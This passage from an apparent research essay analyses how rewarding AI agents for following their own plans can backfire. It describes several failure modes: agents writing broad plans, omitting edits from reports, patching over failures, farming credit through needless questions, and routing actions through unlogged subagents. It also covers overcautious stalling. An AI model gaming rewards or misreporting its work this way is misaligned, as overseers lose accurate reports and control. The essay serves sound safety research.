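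The pressure to write broad plans may be strongest on hard tasks. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same task reward, and only a penalty can separate their scores. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents this as an advantage when the penalty targets an action that is definitely bad, because the agent can learn to avoid it before it can do the task. But if the penalty targets departures from the agent's own plan, the attempt with the broadest plan may score highest.

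Nobody seems to have tested whether plans become broader when training rewards agents for following them, but a similar problem occurs in mathematics. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), a model writes a "preplan" about the problem and then a plan for solving it, and earns reward if the two agree. Without a further penalty on style, the model can earn this reward by making the preplan resemble a worked solution, which the later plan then matches trivially. The preplan becomes too detailed rather than too broad, but the reward creates the same incentive to write a standard that is easy to meet.

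### Other behaviour the reward could teach

An agent might learn to stick to a bad plan. Suppose each of the three scores in the first stage of PilotRL counts for up to 1 point, with adherence averaged over the run. An agent that follows the plan perfectly but fails the task gets 2 points, one for format and one for adherence, which is the same total as an agent that ignores the plan and finishes efficiently. The agent that wrote the cover-up patch in export/dates.py could get all 3 points because it followed the plan and the test passed.

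Lu and colleagues also measured how following an outdated plan affects performance. In one test, their trained agent succeeded 68.24% of the time when the plan changed after every action, but only 53.28% when it changed after every five. The agent had trained with constant revisions, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, rewarding an agent for keeping to its original approved plan could substantially lower its success rate if it can't easily amend the plan.

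The agent might instead avoid penalties by doing very little. When Li and Shi trained with penalties but no reward for finishing, success fell to zero in every training run. A reward for finishing prevents that extreme, but an agent could still ask about every small decision if questions protect it from penalties. *IntentRL* (2026) trained research agents to ask users about their aims, but the first stage of training produced repeated and irrelevant questions, so the researchers added penalties to discourage them. In the invoice task, an agent with this habit might stop to ask before running the existing tests.

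An agent can also avoid the penalty by hiding a departure. If the grader detects a departure with probability d, the expected penalty is dL, so the agent can reduce it by making departures harder to detect. This is easy when the grader relies on the agent's final report. The agent in run D, for example, could leave the edit to export/money.py out of its report.

Shen found that rewarding good reports was enough to make them stop matching the work. In a repair workflow, task training pushed the reported score close to its maximum while the amount of repair actually done fell. Blocking forbidden actions doesn't remove this problem. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), enforcing each agent's scope prevented the harm that came from crossing it, but agents could still misreport their own state while staying in scope.

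A grader should therefore use the tool records and the diff instead of the agent's account. That removes the simplest way to hide an edit, but an agent could still learn to act through a script or subagent that the records don't cover.

Agents can also learn to match a plan's wording without following the plan. *Plan Before Search* (2026) rewards a search agent when its reasoning shares enough words with its plan. To discourage word-for-word copying, it gives full reward once the overlap passes a threshold, so further copying adds no reward. The measure still can't detect an agent that repeats the plan and then does something else.

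### Having a separate model write the plan

If another model writes the plan and doesn't learn from the agent's reward, the agent can't avoid penalties by making the plan broader. The first stage of PilotRL has this protection because DeepSeek-V3 supplies the plan. To train an agent to stay in scope, the developer would also have to stop the planner from revising the plan to fit each of the agent's departures from it.

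The separation can reduce performance. In the table above, separately trained planners and executors scored 3.9 points lower on average than single models that did both jobs. They also missed the final stage of joint training, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

The protection disappears if training rewards the planner when the executor follows its plan. In the second stage of PilotRL, one part of the plan-quality score measures how easily the agent could follow the plan, based partly on whether it did. A broad plan could score well on this part. Another part measures whether the plan leads to the right result, which should penalize empty plans but not useful plans that permit too much.

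Training an agent on someone else's plans also differs from how products such as Claude Code work, where the agent writes the plan itself. This training might teach the agent to respect limits, but it wouldn't teach it to propose good ones. A developer could train the two skills separately and judge the agent's plans by how well they match limits people have written for the same task.

### Putting a price on breadth

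A developer could deduct an amount b from the reward for a broad plan. Breadth would then pay only if:

qc + b < pL

With the numbers from the illustration and q = 0.1, b would have to be at least 0.13 to remove the advantage.

The difficulty is measuring breadth. *CROCODIL* (2026) solves a related problem by comparing the size of a model's code edit with the size of the developer's own edit for the same task. For each edit, it calculates:

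D = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

If Dₘ measures the size of the model's edit and Dₕ the size of the developer's, the reward for similarity is 1 / (1 + αDₘ/Dₕ). With α set to 1 for illustration, an edit the same size as the developer's earns 0.5, and one ten times as large earns about 0.09. Because the reward depends on the ratio, a large edit doesn't count against the model when the task needs one.

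In training, developers often have a known solution, so they could compare the files a plan permits with the files that solution changes. But counting files can miss the most important permissions. In the invoice task, adding export/money.py to the plan increases the count by only one, while a harmless plan to correct spelling might list fifty files.

Penalizing agents for broad plans also encourages them to write plans that are too narrow, which raises p and leads to more interruptions. *CROCODIL* penalizes finished edits, and no one seems to have tested a penalty on what a plan permits.

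### Penalising only unapproved additions

A reward meant to keep agents in scope shouldn't penalise skipped or reordered steps. Li and Shi similarly advise developers, for training in general, to penalise specific bad actions that a program can verify and never to penalise a lack of progress.

In one experiment, researchers trained agents on tasks in a computer terminal and penalised destructive commands. These agents committed an average of 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on results alone. The penalised agents also issued about three times as many productive commands. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so it isn't clear how well the method works for an agent that usually succeeds.

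Without a penalty for omissions, something else has to discourage the agent from skipping useful work. *AgentLTL* (2026), which trains agents to follow procedural rules, notes that an agent rewarded for compliance alone could do almost nothing and still score well. It combines a compliance score with scores for correct answers and for similarity to a reference run. Compliance rose from 0.511 to 0.770 and correctness from 0.296 to 0.728. *AiXapply* (2026), a system that inserts suggested code into files, penalises side effects more heavily than incomplete edits, with weights of 0.35 and 0.25.

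The penalty also has to be large enough. Shen shows that, for an ideally trained agent, it must exceed the extra reward that the best violation earns over the best permitted run. Call that difference G. If the agent writes its own plan, the penalty must also be small enough that breadth doesn't pay:

G < L < qc/p

With q = 0.1 and the earlier values of c and p, the upper limit is about 0.07. If overreach can earn the agent an extra 0.4, no penalty meets both conditions, because a penalty small enough not to encourage broad plans would be too small to stop overreach. This conflict doesn't arise in Shen's experiments because the agent can't rewrite the limits.

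Another weakness of a single fixed penalty for the whole run is that it doesn't increase after the first unapproved edit, even if the agent makes nineteen more. Penalizing each unapproved change would avoid that but might encourage the agent to combine many changes into one action, so the grader would need to count affected files or effects instead of tool calls.

### Rewarding timely amendments

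If the agent can amend a specific plan cheaply before acting, it has less reason to write a broad one. Let a be the cost to the agent of proposing an amendment. If the user accepts these proposals, the specific plan costs pa instead of pL, so breadth pays only when:

qc < pa

With a = 0.02 and the earlier values of p and c, a broad plan no longer benefits the agent once q exceeds 0.03, which is a much easier threshold for an approver to meet than 0.75.

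The developer could also add a small credit for asking necessary questions. Tu and Tu add 0.10 to the reward for a correct referral to a person and subtract up to 0.75 for severe actions that the software blocked. They didn't train a version without the credit, so its effect is unknown. Li and Shi removed a similar credit, for actions such as meeting a requirement before going ahead, and found that agents then learned compliance more slowly and less reliably.

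An agent could exploit this credit by deliberately writing an incomplete plan. For example, it could leave export/dates.py out of the invoice plan, then earn the credit by asking to add it. To prevent that, an amendment should never earn more than a plan that covered the foreseeable work from the start.

A developer could also restrict the credit to tasks that contain a hidden reason to ask, such as the fault in shared/timezone.py, and penalize questions in ordinary tasks. Someone would then have to decide in advance which discoveries justify a question. People disagree about this, so an agent trained on one team's answers may ask too much or too little for another.

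### Checking a sample by hand

People can label a sample of runs for overreach using the user's request, the plan and the tool records, without seeing the adherence score. If adherence improves during training but the labelled rate of overreach doesn't fall, the agent has probably learned to raise the score rather than stay in scope. Comparing plans from early and late in training would then show whether they have become broader.

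Some evidence suggests that automatic judges can agree closely with a person. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a human annotator labelled 100 trajectories without seeing the model judge's answers, and the two agreed on 97% of the labels for exceeding authorisation. But high agreement can be misleading if overreach is rare. At the 0.79% rate of Tu and Tu's trained agent, a judge that never reported excessive authority would be right more than 99% of the time.

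Finding rare faults also requires a large sample. If 1% of runs contain overreach, checking 100 random runs has a 63% chance of finding at least one case, and checking 300 has a 95% chance. One pass of a training run the size of PilotRL's has 91,600 attempts, and labelling 1% of them at ten minutes each would take about 153 hours. A developer can reduce the work by checking more of the runs with broad plans or unusual tool use, while keeping a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

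The labels should stay out of the reward if the developer wants an independent check. Otherwise, the agent may also learn what the labellers tend to miss.

### Using adherence without training on it

A developer can use departures from a plan to choose which runs a person should review. Even a judge that raises as many false alarms as Jia's could be useful for this, because a reviewer can dismiss each one in a minute or two. The same false alarms in a reward would teach the agent to avoid harmless actions.

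The filter also puts less pressure on the agent to write broad plans, as long as its results aren't used in training. If the developer discards every flagged run and trains the next model on the rest, the filter acts as a reward. The training data would then favour broad plans because they produce fewer flags.

Evaluating agents on adherence also creates some pressure, because developers keep the versions that score well. This pressure is usually much weaker than the pressure from training on the score. For example, Tu and Tu used a test score to choose one of three trained models, but each model had learned from 12,000 attempts. Over many releases, a team that always picks the version with the highest adherence could still end up with the version that writes the loosest plans. Reporting plan breadth and labelled overreach alongside adherence would help the team notice this.

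Comparing models is safer when someone other than the agent sets the limits. In *ScopeBench*, the client sets them, so an agent can't improve its result by writing a broader plan. Developers can penalize violations of limits like these in training and use plan adherence only to choose which runs to review. If reviewers then find that most flags concern ordinary test runs, the developer can change the filter the same day, whereas correcting a reward that taught the agent to avoid those tests would require retraining.
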